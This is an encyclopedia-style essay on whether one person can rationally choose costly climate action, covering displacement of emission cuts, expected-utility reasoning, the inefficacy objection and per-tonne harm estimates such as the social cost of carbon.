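# Whether an individual can decide rationally on costly climate action without knowing what difference it makes

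## The choice and what the chooser does not know

Individual climate action means steps people take to lower the greenhouse gas emissions from their own consumption, such as driving or flying less, eating less meat or living in a smaller house. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, decision theorists and economists have disputed whether a costly step like this makes sense for someone who wants less climate harm. Each step is tiny compared with global emissions, and nobody can observe its effect. Some writers conclude that one person's restraint changes nothing. Others reply that each tonne of carbon dioxide causes some harm on average, and that this average is enough to decide on. Still others doubt that anyone can work out the average, or look for reasons to cut emissions that hold whatever the effect.

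Suppose a woman who cares about climate change drives ten miles a day in an average diesel car. In a year the car emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2), according to the economist Christoph Semken's *The Marginal Impact of Emission Reductions* (2024). Eating five servings of beef, lamb or pork a week for a year comes to the same amount. The average American car emits 404 grams a mile, the official US figure that the philosopher Avram Hiller uses in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, so it emits a tonne a year at nearly seven miles a day. The woman could cycle instead. She would save on fuel but lose time and arrive wet, and she reckons that, overall, the change would be as bad for her as losing $100 a year. The $100 is invented, but the puzzle requires some loss of this sort, because a change that left her better off would be worth making without any climate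 argument.

Her tonne is about a fifth of the average person's annual emissions. World emissions from fossil fuels and industry have stayed just below five tonnes per person for over a decade, according to Our World in Data's *CO₂ emissions per capita* (2025). The American average was 14.5 tonnes in 2025, according to EconDash, which aggregates Our World in Data's figures. Climate Change Tracker's *United States of America's Progress and Recent Impact* includes methane and the other greenhouse gases and puts the average at around 18.1 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. *Climate & lifestyle*, by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, gives an older range of 5 to 20 tonnes of CO2 for a typical life in a rich country.

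All these averages depend on which emissions are counted. Most national figures cover what a country burns at home. Consumption-based figures add the emissions behind imports and subtract those behind exports, as Our World in Data's *Per capita consumption-based CO₂ emissions* (2026) explains, so they come closer to what a person's purchases cause. Neither kind assigns international flights to any country, so if the woman gave up a long-haul holiday, her country's average would not change.

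### Contribution and counterfactual effect

People use "impact" for two quantities. A person's contribution is the emissions that an accountant can attribute to her, regardless of what would have happened without her. Her counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if she acts and what happens if she does not. Carbon calculators measure contribution, but someone who wants to know what her restraint achieves needs to know its counterfactual effect.

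If she leaves a tank of diesel in the pump, her contribution falls by the full tank. The station then sells the same diesel to the next customer, and the same carbon atoms reach the air. But Hiller, who uses this example, points out that this customer leaves in the pump the tank he would otherwise have bought. Another driver buys that one, and so on, so that at any moment the world has burned one tank less than it would have. She therefore can't judge her effect by whether those particular atoms reach the air. Her effect falls short of her contribution only if somebody in the queue burns more than he otherwise would, for example because her restraint lowered the price a little. Displacement is the part of her cut that other people undo in this way.

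Contribution and effect can differ much more than this. If she gives up a seat on a plane that leaves anyway, her contribution falls by the seat's share of the emissions, but the airline burns almost the same fuel. Hiller notes that some airlines flew nearly empty planes during the pandemic just to keep their airport slots, though these were a tiny share of all flights. Conversely, if she talks a neighbour out of buying a second car, her own contribution does not change, but her effect may be to cut emissions by a tonne or more.

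A person's own contribution may still matter morally. Hiller reads the philosopher John Broome as concerned with the particles a person emits, whether or not somebody else would have emitted them in her place. Anyone who holds that view can ignore the fuel market, but the woman in the example has to consider it because she wants there to be less climate harm.

### From the choice to the harm

Her choice may change total emissions, which change the climate, and climate change harms people. Her choice may also lead others to emit less, or more.

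At the first link she does not know how much displacement to expect, and it could be total. Founders Pledge explains that where a government has put a firm cap on emissions, a person who uses less coal-fired electricity frees an allowance that somebody else will use, so the total stays the same. Economists call this the waterbed effect. She cannot find the answer in emissions statistics either. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 for the year, and 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2 once deforestation and other land use are included. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives the range around the fossil projection as a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, a spread of some 800 million tonnes. The Global Carbon Project's estimates of historical fossil emissions are also now about 300 million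 tonnes a year higher than they were in 2025. The European Commission's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026) implies a fossil total for 2025 about 1.5 billion tonnes above the Global Carbon Project's, though differences in what each body counts may explain some of that. One tonne is too small to detect within any of these gaps. Even a perfect inventory would not show what the total would have been had she made the other choice.

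The second link is firmer, at least on average. Every five years of emissions at current levels add around 0.1°C to peak warming, according to a United Nations finding that Eco-Business reports in *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. That averages less than half a trillionth of a degree per tonne. But the philosophers Asker and Stefánsson stress in *Climate Change and Decision Theory* that nobody can know beforehand what effect, if any, a single act of emission will have on the climate. Weather is chaotic, and there may be thresholds at unknown levels where the outcome changes abruptly.

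The chooser also does not know how much warming will harm people. Every additional fraction of a degree raises the risk of severe human impacts and of irreversible change in ice sheets, permafrost and ocean circulation, according to a United Nations summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The amount of harm depends on how people adapt and how rich they become over a long period, since Asker and Stefánsson estimate that emitted greenhouse gas stays in the atmosphere for 300 to 1,000 years. Estimates of the harm therefore differ. Hiller reports Broome's calculation that the lifetime emissions of one person in a developed country take about six months of life from other people under a low-damage model and six to seven years under a high-damage one.

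She knows least about the indirect effects of her cycling, including whether they would reduce or increase emissions. Her neighbours might take up cycling when they see her do it. They might also find her tiresome, or she might put into cycling the energy she would otherwise have given to a campaign.

A little algebra holds the links together. Suppose that other people undo a fraction d of her tonne, and that her example leads them to cut a further m tonnes. The world then emits 1 − d + m tonnes less than it would have. Let h be the marginal impact, the expected change in climate harm from one tonne more or less, given everyone else's emissions. The harm that she can expect to prevent is

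(1 − d + m) × h

Semken defines marginal impact in physical outcomes up to 2100 and takes the expected emissions of the whole world as given. A figure for h therefore starts at the second link and leaves out d and m. Economists often state h in money, as the social cost of carbon, and one widely used estimate is $185 a tonne. If she cuts one tonne, others undo 40% of it and nobody copies her, she prevents $111 of expected harm. If others still undo 40% but also cut half a tonne because of her, she prevents about $204. Under a watertight emissions cap, with d at 1 and m at zero, she prevents nothing, however large h is.

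### Deciding with probabilities

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the chooser does not know what her options will bring, and its standard rule is expected utility theory. The chooser lists the possible outcomes of each option, rates how good each outcome is by her own values, multiplies each rating by the probability of that outcome if she takes the option, and adds up the products. In the notation of Asker and Stefánsson, the expected utility of an option a is

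EU(a) = Σ u(o) × p(o ‖ a)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, u is the rating and p is her degree of belief. A rational person, on this theory, picks the option with the highest total. Expected harm is the same sum with only the harms in it. A certain loss of $185 spread thinly over millions of people has an expected harm of $185, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that costs $185 million.

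The rule does not require her ever to observe the difference she made. Hiller draws a comparison with smoking. Each cigarette shortens life expectancy by 11 minutes, according to one research letter. A smoker will never find out which cigarette, if any, did the damage, but she can still count the 11 minutes when she decides whether to light one.

The upright bars in the formula stand for "if she takes the option", and there is a dispute over which of two ways to read that phrase. On the causal reading, she counts only what her choice causes, while on the evidential reading she may also count what it indicates. If people like her tend to reason alike, her decision to keep driving is a sign that they will keep driving too, though she does not cause them to. Asker and Stefánsson use the causal reading for most of their discussion, and it is the one that matches the counterfactual effect.

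The harder problem is where the probabilities come from. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk because she knows the odds but not where the ball will land. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, in which nobody can specify the odds. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence does not justify any single set of probabilities. Suppose one competent economist puts the displaced share of the chooser's tonne at 0.2, another puts it at 0.8, and no evidence rules out either. At $185 a tonne, her cut prevents $148 of harm on the first estimate and $37 on the second. Giving up the car costs her $100, so if she counts other people's losses as fully as her own, she has reason to give it up on the first estimate and keep it on the second. If she weights the estimates equally, the expected harm prevented is $92.50, and she keeps driving by a margin of $7.50. But she made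 up those weights.

Hiller classes individual climate decisions as cases of Knight's uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, but still reasons about expected harm. Asker and Stefánsson set aside Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. They say that no climate option comes with ready-made odds, so all the probabilities are the chooser's own degrees of belief. Anyone who has such beliefs can then calculate expected harm, but this does not make the beliefs any better. The average warming from a tonne of emissions looks a good deal like risk, unlike the chooser's influence on her neighbours or the state of the world's poor in the year 2400.

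### Whose harm she counts

Expected utility theory evaluates options by how well they serve a person's aims, whatever those aims are. Whether morality requires someone to cut emissions is a separate question, since a duty may bind a person who does not care about the climate. Most of the literature is about duty, but its arguments also bear on rational choice because they depend largely on what a single cut does. Asker and Stefánsson also read much of the moral debate as being about what decision theory recommends to a person who worries about the climate.

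The two questions can still have different answers. If we ignore displacement and influence, her tonne does $185 of harm. If she counts everyone's losses equally, she compares $185 with $100 and cycles. If she gives a stranger's loss a tenth of the weight of her own, she compares $18.50 with $100 and keeps the car. That choice is rational given her aims, even if she morally ought to do more.

If the chooser gives no weight to other people, she counts only her own share of the $185 of harm. Spread evenly over about 8.2 billion people, that share is about two hundred-millionths of a dollar. Even if she lived somewhere so exposed that she bore a thousand times the average, it would be about two thousandths of a cent. None of the uncertainty above matters to her choice, because the average share would have to be too low by a factor of more than four billion before cycling was worthwhile for her.

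Yet if all 8.2 billion people made the same cut at the same cost, each would pay $100 and avoid $185 of harm, a gain of $85. This is a collective action problem, because each person bears the whole cost of her own cut while the benefit spreads over everyone. Each does better for herself by not cutting, but all end up worse off than if everyone had cut. The best-known models are the tragedy of the commons and, for two players, the prisoner's dilemma. Asker and Stefánsson add that private decisions are only part of the climate problem, since governments and large companies account for most of it.

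The question of whether an individual can decide rationally arises only if she gives weight to harm that falls on others. If cutting her emissions costs her $100 and prevents $185 of harm to others, she breaks even when she values a stranger's dollar at 54 cents. If others undo 40% of her cut, she has to value it at 90 cents to break even.

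## The case that one person's cuts make no difference

If people count only their own losses, then unsurprisingly nobody cuts. Proponents of the inefficacy objection go further and claim that even someone who cares as much about the victims of climate change as about herself has no climate reason to cut, because her cut changes nothing that matters to those victims. If they are right, the woman with the car can keep driving without making anyone worse off, and she doesn't need to know anything about displacement or damage estimates to decide.

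Galvin and Harris (2014), in *Individual Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Climate Change*, call one person's inability to affect climate change "causal impotence". Climate change is the same whether Jones drives to the coffee shop or stays at home, because everyone else carries on as before. They add that this is true each time he drives, so on this view a lifetime of trips makes no difference either.

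### From the pasture to the Sunday drive

The argument usually starts with the shared pasture in Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly 1 in Hardin's units, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose the damage is three times his gain and a hundred herdsmen share it equally. He loses only about 0.03, so he adds the animal. The other herdsmen do the same until the pasture fails. Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, since polluters put something into the commons instead of taking something out.

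Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, rejects the common view that a herder who foresees the ruin of the pasture should cut her herd to a size that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. If she removes an animal, she bears the whole loss, while the benefit is spread across all the animals on the pasture. Other herders' animals can also eat the grass she saves, so a few careless herders can undo the restraint of many. Since every herder can see this, none can expect enough others to hold back. Johnson thinks the only reason for restraint is to save the pasture, and because one person's restraint has no reasonable chance of doing that, he concludes that she has no obligation to make the sacrifice.

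Johnson concedes that the climate differs from the pasture in that one person's cuts in CO2 emissions give nobody else an incentive to emit more. This ignores the effect of her cuts on the price of fuel, but if it is even roughly true, it weakens his case, because others would not cancel out her cuts. That leaves the ordinary collective action problem, which gives no reason against cutting to someone who values other people's benefit as much as her own.

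The prisoner's dilemma seems to close this gap. In Asker and Stefánsson's version, police catch two would-be bank robbers, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, each gets eight years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. Each robber does better by confessing whatever the other does, serving eight years instead of ten if the other confesses and none instead of one if the other stays silent. So both confess and serve eight years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

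The argument about a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling SUV can take the same form. Here "the crisis" means some especially harmful degree of climate change that the world could still avoid. We assume that it will happen unless most other people and companies change their ways.

| | Others carry on as before | Others change their ways |
|---|---|---|
| She goes for the drive | Crisis, and she enjoys the drive | No crisis, and she enjoys the drive |
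| She stays at home | Crisis, and she misses the drive | No crisis, and she misses the drive |

If others carry on as they are, the crisis comes whether or not one person goes for a drive. If others change, the crisis is averted whether or not she goes. She may as well have the drive in both cases, so she doesn't need to estimate how likely the others are to change. Caring about the crisis makes no difference, because her choice doesn't affect the climate in either case.

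### The search for a principle

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) considers whether the drive is wrong for some other reason. He looks for a defensible moral principle that forbids it and rejects each candidate in turn.

The most obvious moral reason not to take a Sunday drive is the duty not to harm others. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that his drive is "neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming", because the warming will happen without it and the drive would not cause it alone. He accepts that an act can sometimes cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. If three people are enough to push a car over a cliff with someone inside, and five are already pushing, he says that a sixth who joins in still causes harm, because the sixth intends it and is doing something unusual. Similarly, people say that a struck match caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen,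 which is always there. The Sunday driver does not intend any warming and does nothing unusual, so on Sinnott-Armstrong's account the drive does not cause harm.

This test may work as an account of blame, but it does not answer the woman's question, which is whether there would be less harm if she stayed at home. The sixth pusher is guilty even though the car would have gone over anyway, and someone with innocent intentions and ordinary habits can leave the world worse off than it would otherwise have been. The woman therefore cannot work out the answer from her intentions or her neighbours' habits.

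A second principle is that people should not make a problem worse. Sinnott-Armstrong compares his drive to pouring a quart of water into a flooding river. The water adds to the flood, but the town downstream is no worse off. He holds that climate change gets worse only if more people or animals suffer, and that no storm, flood or heat wave can be traced to his drive. That last point is weak evidence, because harm can be real even if no one can trace it, as with Hiller's cigarettes. The comparison is a stronger argument, but only if one more quart leaves every house no wetter than before.

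Other principles concern what people do together. One forbids any act that would have bad results if everyone did it. But having no children isn't wrong, even though it would be disastrous if nobody had any. Another forbids joining a group whose combined acts cause harm. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines an airport where everyone talks so loudly that some passengers miss their flights. He thinks it isn't wrong for one more person to talk loudly if the others will do so anyway.

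Even if all these replies succeed, they show only that the drive breaks no moral duty. Someone who wants less climate harm has a reason to prevent some whether or not she has a duty to. The only part of the replies that matters to her is their factual premise that the drive harms nobody.

### Warming as an effect of the whole

In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) offer a new defence of the premise that one person's cuts make no difference. "Joyguzzling" is their word for driving a gas guzzler purely for fun, and they argue that no moral requirement forbids emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gas for enjoyment. Part of their defence is that climate harm is emergent, meaning that it belongs to a large collection but not to its individual members. Oil is slimy and yellowish, but a single molecule of oil is neither. They think it equally misleading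 to say that single molecules of greenhouse gas increase climate harm. They add that oil in an engine makes a breakdown less likely, but it is implausible that each molecule lowers the risk by one part in 10²⁵.

Chappell (2020), in *Emergence and Incremental Impact*, answers that one more greenhouse gas molecule can increase the harm when added to the huge number already in the air, and that nobody claims a lone molecule is harmful. Similarly, it takes at least 275 water molecules to form the crystal structure of ice, so adding the 275th makes the difference, although no single molecule is icy.

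The engine shows why some steps must matter. Let P(n) be the chance that the engine fails with n molecules of oil in it, and let N be the number in a full engine. Then

P(0) − P(N) = [P(0) − P(1)] + [P(1) − P(2)] + … + [P(N − 1) − P(N)]

The left side is the protection a full load of oil gives. If no molecule changed the risk, every bracket on the right would be zero, and the oil would give no protection. The brackets need not be equal. The first molecule probably does nothing, in which case the later ones must average more than an equal share.

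I think this refutes the claim that no single emission ever makes a difference. It does not prove that the woman's tonne makes one, because other emissions might be the ones that do. Chappell adds that because we cannot know where the current total stands, we should expect each extra molecule to carry an equal share of the harm. Whether that holds depends on how much people know about the present climate and on how harm rises with each tonne.

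### A cost without a point

Some versions of the objection do not depend on emergence. Budolfson, in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, calls it implausible to deny that individual emissions play a causal role in harm. His version rests on the principle that, roughly, if you know that an action would be costly to you, and neither anyone's welfare nor anyone's rights give a significant reason for it, you are not required to do it.

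It is hard to reject the principle that you have no obligation to do something if there is no significant reason to do it. Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, illustrates it with a town at risk of flooding. A levee would prevent the flood if enough townspeople helped to build it, but you know that far too few are helping. You seem to have no obligation to add your pointless share. Freiman takes no stand on whether the climate version of the argument succeeds, and the principle alone cannot settle that. It applies to emissions only if there is no significant reason to cut them, which is the point in dispute.

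Budolfson argues from an example in which each person makes a small difference. An asteroid will destroy the Earth unless everyone gathers in Kansas and fires a ray gun at it. Most people won't go, so the planet is doomed, but each person who goes delays the end by a thousandth of a second. Budolfson thinks it is obvious that nobody has to spend a week of their remaining time on the trip.

With about 8.2 billion people alive, an extra thousandth of a second each comes to some 95 days of human life, and the trip to Kansas takes seven days. Anyone who adds up small benefits across people and counts everyone equally should therefore make the trip. Budolfson's verdict requires that such benefits do not add up in this way, and he defends that with another case. In it, 10,000 men are about to suffer an hour of torture, each with a dial set at 9,999, where one more notch makes no difference that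 anyone can feel. You must either turn every dial up by one notch, which adds 10,000 units of pain, or subject one more man to the full 9,999. Budolfson says that you should plainly turn up the dials, although this adds more pain in total.

I share that judgment, but it is little help with the car. It shows that an hour of torture for one person is worse than an equal or slightly larger sum of pain in imperceptible pieces. The woman would lose $100 worth of time and wet clothes, so the horror of torture can't explain why her loss would outweigh the harm to others. Climate harm also may not arrive in imperceptible pieces. Heat waves and floods kill particular people, and a tiny chance of contributing to a death is different from a tiny discomfort for everybody.

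Budolfson's version also covers less than Sinnott-Armstrong's. It applies to emissions that a reasonable person could avoid only by giving up something important. It excludes wasteful emissions, which she could avoid without significant sacrifice, and a drive purely for fun may well be wasteful. How much the woman would sacrifice by not driving to work is debatable. Budolfson thinks that cycling to work carries a much greater risk of a fatal accident than driving, and that the woman's family bears part of that risk. If so, her $100 is too low.

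### What they ask of people instead

These writers still call for collective action. Hardin's remedy for a commons was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and laws, and the philosophers want individuals to help bring it about. Johnson thinks each person must work for a collective agreement and then keep to it, even at a cost to herself. Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, agrees with Johnson's analysis but bases the duty partly on the harm people would otherwise contribute to. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it is better to "enjoy your Sunday driving while working to change the law" to make such driving illegal.

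Budolfson illustrates the division of labour with a stampede. Everyone in the crowd carries a button, and if more than half press it, the crowd stops safely. Anyone who just stops running is trampled to death, so each person should press the button and keep running. Pressing the button stands for supporting good climate policy. Freiman replies that one person's vote or protest is usually as futile as one person's bike ride.

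Most of them also allow that cutting may be a fine thing to do. Johnson calls it permissible and perhaps praiseworthy, provided it does no serious harm to the person's family and does not replace political effort. He thinks it may keep people's spirits up, lets them try out new ways of living, and can convince others that a campaigner is sincere. By 2011 he had moved closer to his critics. In a reply to him, *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011), Hourdequin writes that both of them accept some obligation to reduce personal emissions. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that people who don't waste fuel deserve praise. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong write that it "may well be optimal or virtuous to refrain", in a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *‘JoyGuzzling’* (2018). Budolfson accepts that a symbolic protest can be rational even when it achieves nothing else, but he argues that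 a virtuous person would not cycle to work just to reduce emissions, because she would expose her family to the risk of losing her without really benefiting anyone.

### Harm in degrees

Asker and Stefánsson point out that the table for the Sunday drive treats the climate crisis as something that either happens or doesn't, when the harm from climate change comes in degrees. Even if the crisis comes whatever she does, her drive could still affect how bad it is. The two cells in a column may then contain different climates, so the proof that driving is always the better choice fails. They also find a related error in the objection, which leaves out that an act can carry a large expected harm even if it will most likely do none.

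A 50-mile drive in the average American car emits about 20 kilograms of CO2. At $185 of harm per tonne, and leaving out displacement, the drive does about $3.70 of harm. A driver who counts everyone's losses equally should still go if the drive is worth $20 to her, but should stay at home if it is worth only $3. Her choice may also depend on what other people do. Suppose a tonne does $185 of harm if others carry on emitting and only $100 if they cut their emissions. The drive then does about $3.70 of harm in the first case and about $2 in the second, so a drive worth $3 to her is justified only if others cut. She would then need to estimate how likely that is.

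The same correction weakens several of the comparisons. The airport and levee cases are all or nothing. The passengers either miss their flights or they don't, and a levee that is far too low keeps nobody dry. If a half-built levee saved some of the houses, the few people building it would not be wasting their time. *Don't Join the Joyride* (2019), a reply to Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, separates "overkill" cases from others in which many small acts lead to a bad outcome, and denies that greenhouse gas emissions are overkill.

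Much of the objection still holds. The table is right for someone who cares only about herself, because her own share of the harm from her drive is practically nothing. It is also nearly right for someone whose only aim is to keep the world below some fixed limit, since one person's driving will almost certainly not decide whether the limit holds. Johnson has this kind of aim in mind when he says that the only reason for restraint is to avert the tragedy. But the woman wants there to be less harm, so even a small reduction partly achieves her aim.

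In her case, the objection now has to rest on the factual claim that her cut doesn't change the total harm. That would be true if other people emitted everything she saved, as they would under a watertight emissions cap. It would also be very nearly true if her emissions only made an inevitable disaster happen a moment sooner, as Budolfson says of climate tipping points. These are claims about fuel markets and the climate, which a table of choices cannot establish.

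## The case that every tonne carries expected harm

The woman with the car will never find out whether her tonne hurt anyone, and some philosophers think she doesn't need to. John Broome calls people who say that one person's emissions do no harm "individual denialists". In *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, an annotated list of his papers, Broome (2024) writes that each person's emissions may do harm and "certainly do expected harm". Her driving might change nothing, or it might even do some good by steering a storm away from a city. But more CO2 makes things worse on average, and Broome thinks she should decide on that basis.

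### Working out the expected harm

Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's “Against Denialism”*, sets out Broome's rule, which is the causal version of the expected utility formula with value to everybody in place of the woman's private ratings.

Suppose climate harm comes in lumps. Every million tonnes sets off one flood that does $185 million of damage, and nobody knows how close the world is to the next one. Her tonne then has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a flood. Cycling is the baseline, with a value of zero. Driving gives her $100 of convenience plus that chance of disaster, so, leaving displacement aside, its expected value is

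$100 − (1/1,000,000 × $185,000,000) = −$85

She should cycle, even though driving would almost certainly have hurt nobody. This holds whether the harm comes in small or large amounts, as long as the expected harm per tonne is the same. If a flood came every thousand tonnes and did $185,000 of damage, each tonne would still carry an expected harm of $185.

Lawford-Smith (2016), in *Difference-Making and Individuals' Climate-Related Obligations*, adapts an argument of this kind from Shelly Kagan. In the example, if 1,000 people fly between Australia and New Zealand today, ten people will die from the effects on the climate. Claire is thinking of flying to Dunedin. Her flight matters only if exactly 999 others fly. If she thinks every number of other passengers from 0 to 999 is equally likely, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing about ten deaths, or an expected 0.01 deaths. Lawford-Smith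 adds that if 999 others fly, all 1,000 passengers make the difference, because the ten would have lived if any one of them had stayed at home.

Much of this argument depends on Claire not knowing how many others are flying. If she knew that about 5,000 people were flying, her own flight could not cause that particular harm. Lawford-Smith replies that the real climate has a great many thresholds. Some are huge, such as the point at which the Amazon starts to emit carbon instead of storing it, and one person has almost no chance of deciding whether the world crosses them. Others are tiny, such as the point at which a storm becomes slightly stronger. Lawford-Smith finds it implausible that every extra molecule makes the world worse, and so accepts that some trips do no harm. But no traveller can tell whether hers is one of them, and a trip that comes too late for one threshold may count towards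 the next.

Some harms build up gradually, as when water tables sink and people have to walk further for water. The philosophers Christopher Morgan-Knapp and Charles Goodman imagine a woman in Bangladesh who can sample life at every level of greenhouse gas from today's to a terrible one, in steps equal to the emissions from one leisure drive. She tries the levels repeatedly in random order and rates her suffering each time from 0 to 10. She will often misjudge a single step, but some steps must matter, because her average rating climbs from near 0 to near 10. A driver who can't tell which step is hers should therefore expect to add a little to this woman's suffering, and to that of billions of others.

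As a shortcut, Hiller assigns each drive a share of the total harm from climate change in proportion to the weight of gas it emits. The result is the average harm per tonne, whereas the woman needs the marginal impact. In *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* (2014), Hiller acknowledges that the two differ, because harm doesn't rise in a straight line with emissions, but treats the average as a reasonable estimate as long as nobody knows where the thresholds are. Whether anyone can have the probabilities this requires is a separate dispute.

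She might also ask why she can't ignore a one-in-a-million chance. Lawyers and risk analysts call a risk too small to bother with "de minimis". Hiller objects that people could then escape responsibility by dividing what they do into small enough parts. If a drive across the United States were risky enough to count but a drive to the next town were not, a motorist could cross the country one town at a time without ever taking a risk that counted. Counting expected harm avoids this problem, because the expected harms of the short drives add up to that of the long one.

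### How economists price a tonne

The $185 in these sums is a social cost of carbon. To estimate one, economists run a model of the world's climate and economy twice, with an extra tonne of CO2 in one of the runs. The model works out how much of the gas stays in the air and how much warmer it makes each later year. A damage function then turns the warming into losses, such as poorer harvests and more deaths. The economists put a money value on these losses and subtract one run from the other. If Dₜ is the damage in year t without the extra tonne, Dₜ⁺ is the damage with it, and r is the discount rate, then

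SCC = Σ (Dₜ⁺ − Dₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

They repeat this many times with different values for the uncertain quantities and average the results. This average is an expected harm, so Broome can put it straight into the formula.

The discount rate makes later losses count for less. At 2% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today, and at 3% as about $5. Damage two centuries away hardly counts. Economists usually justify discounting by assuming that people will get richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. A standard formula is r = δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person, η is how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer, and δ is any preference for the present simply because it is the present. With g at 2%, η at 1 and δ at zero, the rate is 2%. If climate change ended growth, the rate would fall to zero and the $100 would count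 in full.

These are partly moral choices. The philosopher Mintz-Woo lists others that go into the models, including how much weight to give inequality and how to compare futures with different numbers of people.

The $185 estimate comes from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, and deaths account for about half of it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated a similar figure, $190, in its 2023 revision. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order that disbanded the federal working group on the social cost of carbon, withdrew its estimates and told the agency to consider dropping the calculation. The order changed how the government makes rules, but it gives the woman no reason to think her tonne does less harm.

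### What the price leaves out

Broome uses the $185 figure but thinks it is too low, partly because of how economists value lives. They generally ask what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Poor people would pay less because they have less money, so a death in a poor country counts for less than one in a rich country. Broome expects most deaths from climate change to be in poor countries. He criticises the Environmental Protection Agency for valuing lives this way in its 2023 revision. The agency relied on the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Broome says economists discredited this criterion 70 years ago.

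The remedy is to give more weight to a dollar that a poor person loses. If a dollar's worth to someone is inversely proportional to her income, a farmer who lives on $1,000 a year and loses $10 suffers as much as a driver on $50,000 who loses $500. The woman has been comparing her own $100 with other people's $185 as if a dollar were worth the same to everyone. If she is well off and the victims are poor, the case for cycling is stronger than that comparison makes it look.

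Broome also points out that the estimates leave out the small chance that climate change destroys civilisation, because economists have no good way of pricing it. They also leave out animals, which take no part in markets. Nye makes a rough estimate of the harm to animals in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?* There are at least 14 wild land vertebrates and 1,400 marine ones for every human being. If a drive shortens one human life by 5.37 hours, and the animals lose the same fraction of a three-year lifespan, each of them loses about 12 minutes. Together they lose about 285 hours, more than fifty times the human loss. Nobody knows whether fish would suffer from warming in proportion to people, so the figure mainly shows how much harm the economic estimates could be missing.

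The estimates also ignore how climate change will alter the number of people who are ever born, and it isn't obvious whether including this would raise or lower the figure. About a fifth of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries or longer, but Broome thinks that if warming stops, people will slowly adapt to the new temperature and it will stop killing them. Heavily discounting the distant future may therefore distort the estimates less than it seems to.

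### Hours of life

Because the money values are so doubtful, Broome also counts the harm in time. He worked backwards from a detailed study of deaths caused by warming and concluded that a tonne of CO2 shortens people's lives by about 4 hours in total. This is an average over everybody in the world. A typical European emits 560 tonnes in a lifetime, enough to shorten people's lives by 2,240 hours, or about three months. At $185 a tonne, the same emissions do $103,600 of damage.

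Broome estimates that the average American's emissions take away half a year of life if the world responds to climate change moderately strongly, and six to seven years if it responds very weakly. Hiller takes both estimates to cover 1,200 tonnes, which works out to about 4 hours of life lost per tonne in the first case and about 47 in the second. So each tonne does more harm if everyone else keeps emitting, although people who give up because nobody else is trying tend to feel the opposite.

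Earlier estimates were higher still. The philosopher John Nolt put the average American's lifetime emissions at 1,840 tonnes and, as Nye reports, concluded that they would kill or severely harm one or two people. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100 if the world did little to cut emissions. Bressler calls this the mortality cost of carbon. In 2024, the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated the economic damage at more than $1,000 a tonne by measuring how output responds to global temperature instead of each country's own.

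| Estimate | What it counts | One tonne | 560 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broome, fairly strong climate policy | Life lost | About 4 hours | About 3 months |
| Broome, very weak climate policy | Life lost | About 47 hours | About 3 years |
| Bressler | Deaths by 2100 | 1/4,434 of a death | About an eighth of a death |
| Nolt | Deaths and severe suffering | 1/1,840 to 1/920 of a person | 0.3 to 0.6 of a person |
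| Resources for the Future | Damage in money, including deaths | $185 | $103,600 |
| Bilal and Känzig | Damage in money | Over $1,000 | Over $560,000 |

The rows don't all measure the same thing, and they can't simply be added up, because the money figures may already include the deaths. Even so, the estimates differ greatly. If Nolt's one victim loses a whole life of 80 years, a tonne takes away about 380 hours of life, nearly a hundred times Broome's lower figure. Hiller, who used to rely on Nolt, now finds Broome's estimates plausible.

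Damage estimates can also be wrong. In December 2025 the journal *Nature* retracted a widely reported 2024 paper by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, which projected that climate change would cut world income by about a fifth within 26 years. Critics had found that unreliable data from one country, Uzbekistan, had a large effect on the result. No row in the table comes from that paper, but several depend on the same kind of statistical work.

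Replacing Nolt's figure with Broome's weakens one of the best-known arguments on this side. Using Nolt's figure, *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* calculates that a 25-mile Sunday drive in a gas guzzler, which emits 14.1 kilograms, does about six hours of harm. It compares the drive to taking a friend out and leaving her stranded for the afternoon, which everyone agrees would be wrong, so the drive should be wrong too. But at Broome's 4 hours a tonne, the same drive takes away about three and a half minutes of life, and at 47 hours a tonne about 40 minutes. Keeping a friend waiting for three minutes is only a little rude, so at the lower figure the comparison hardly settles whether the drive is wrong.

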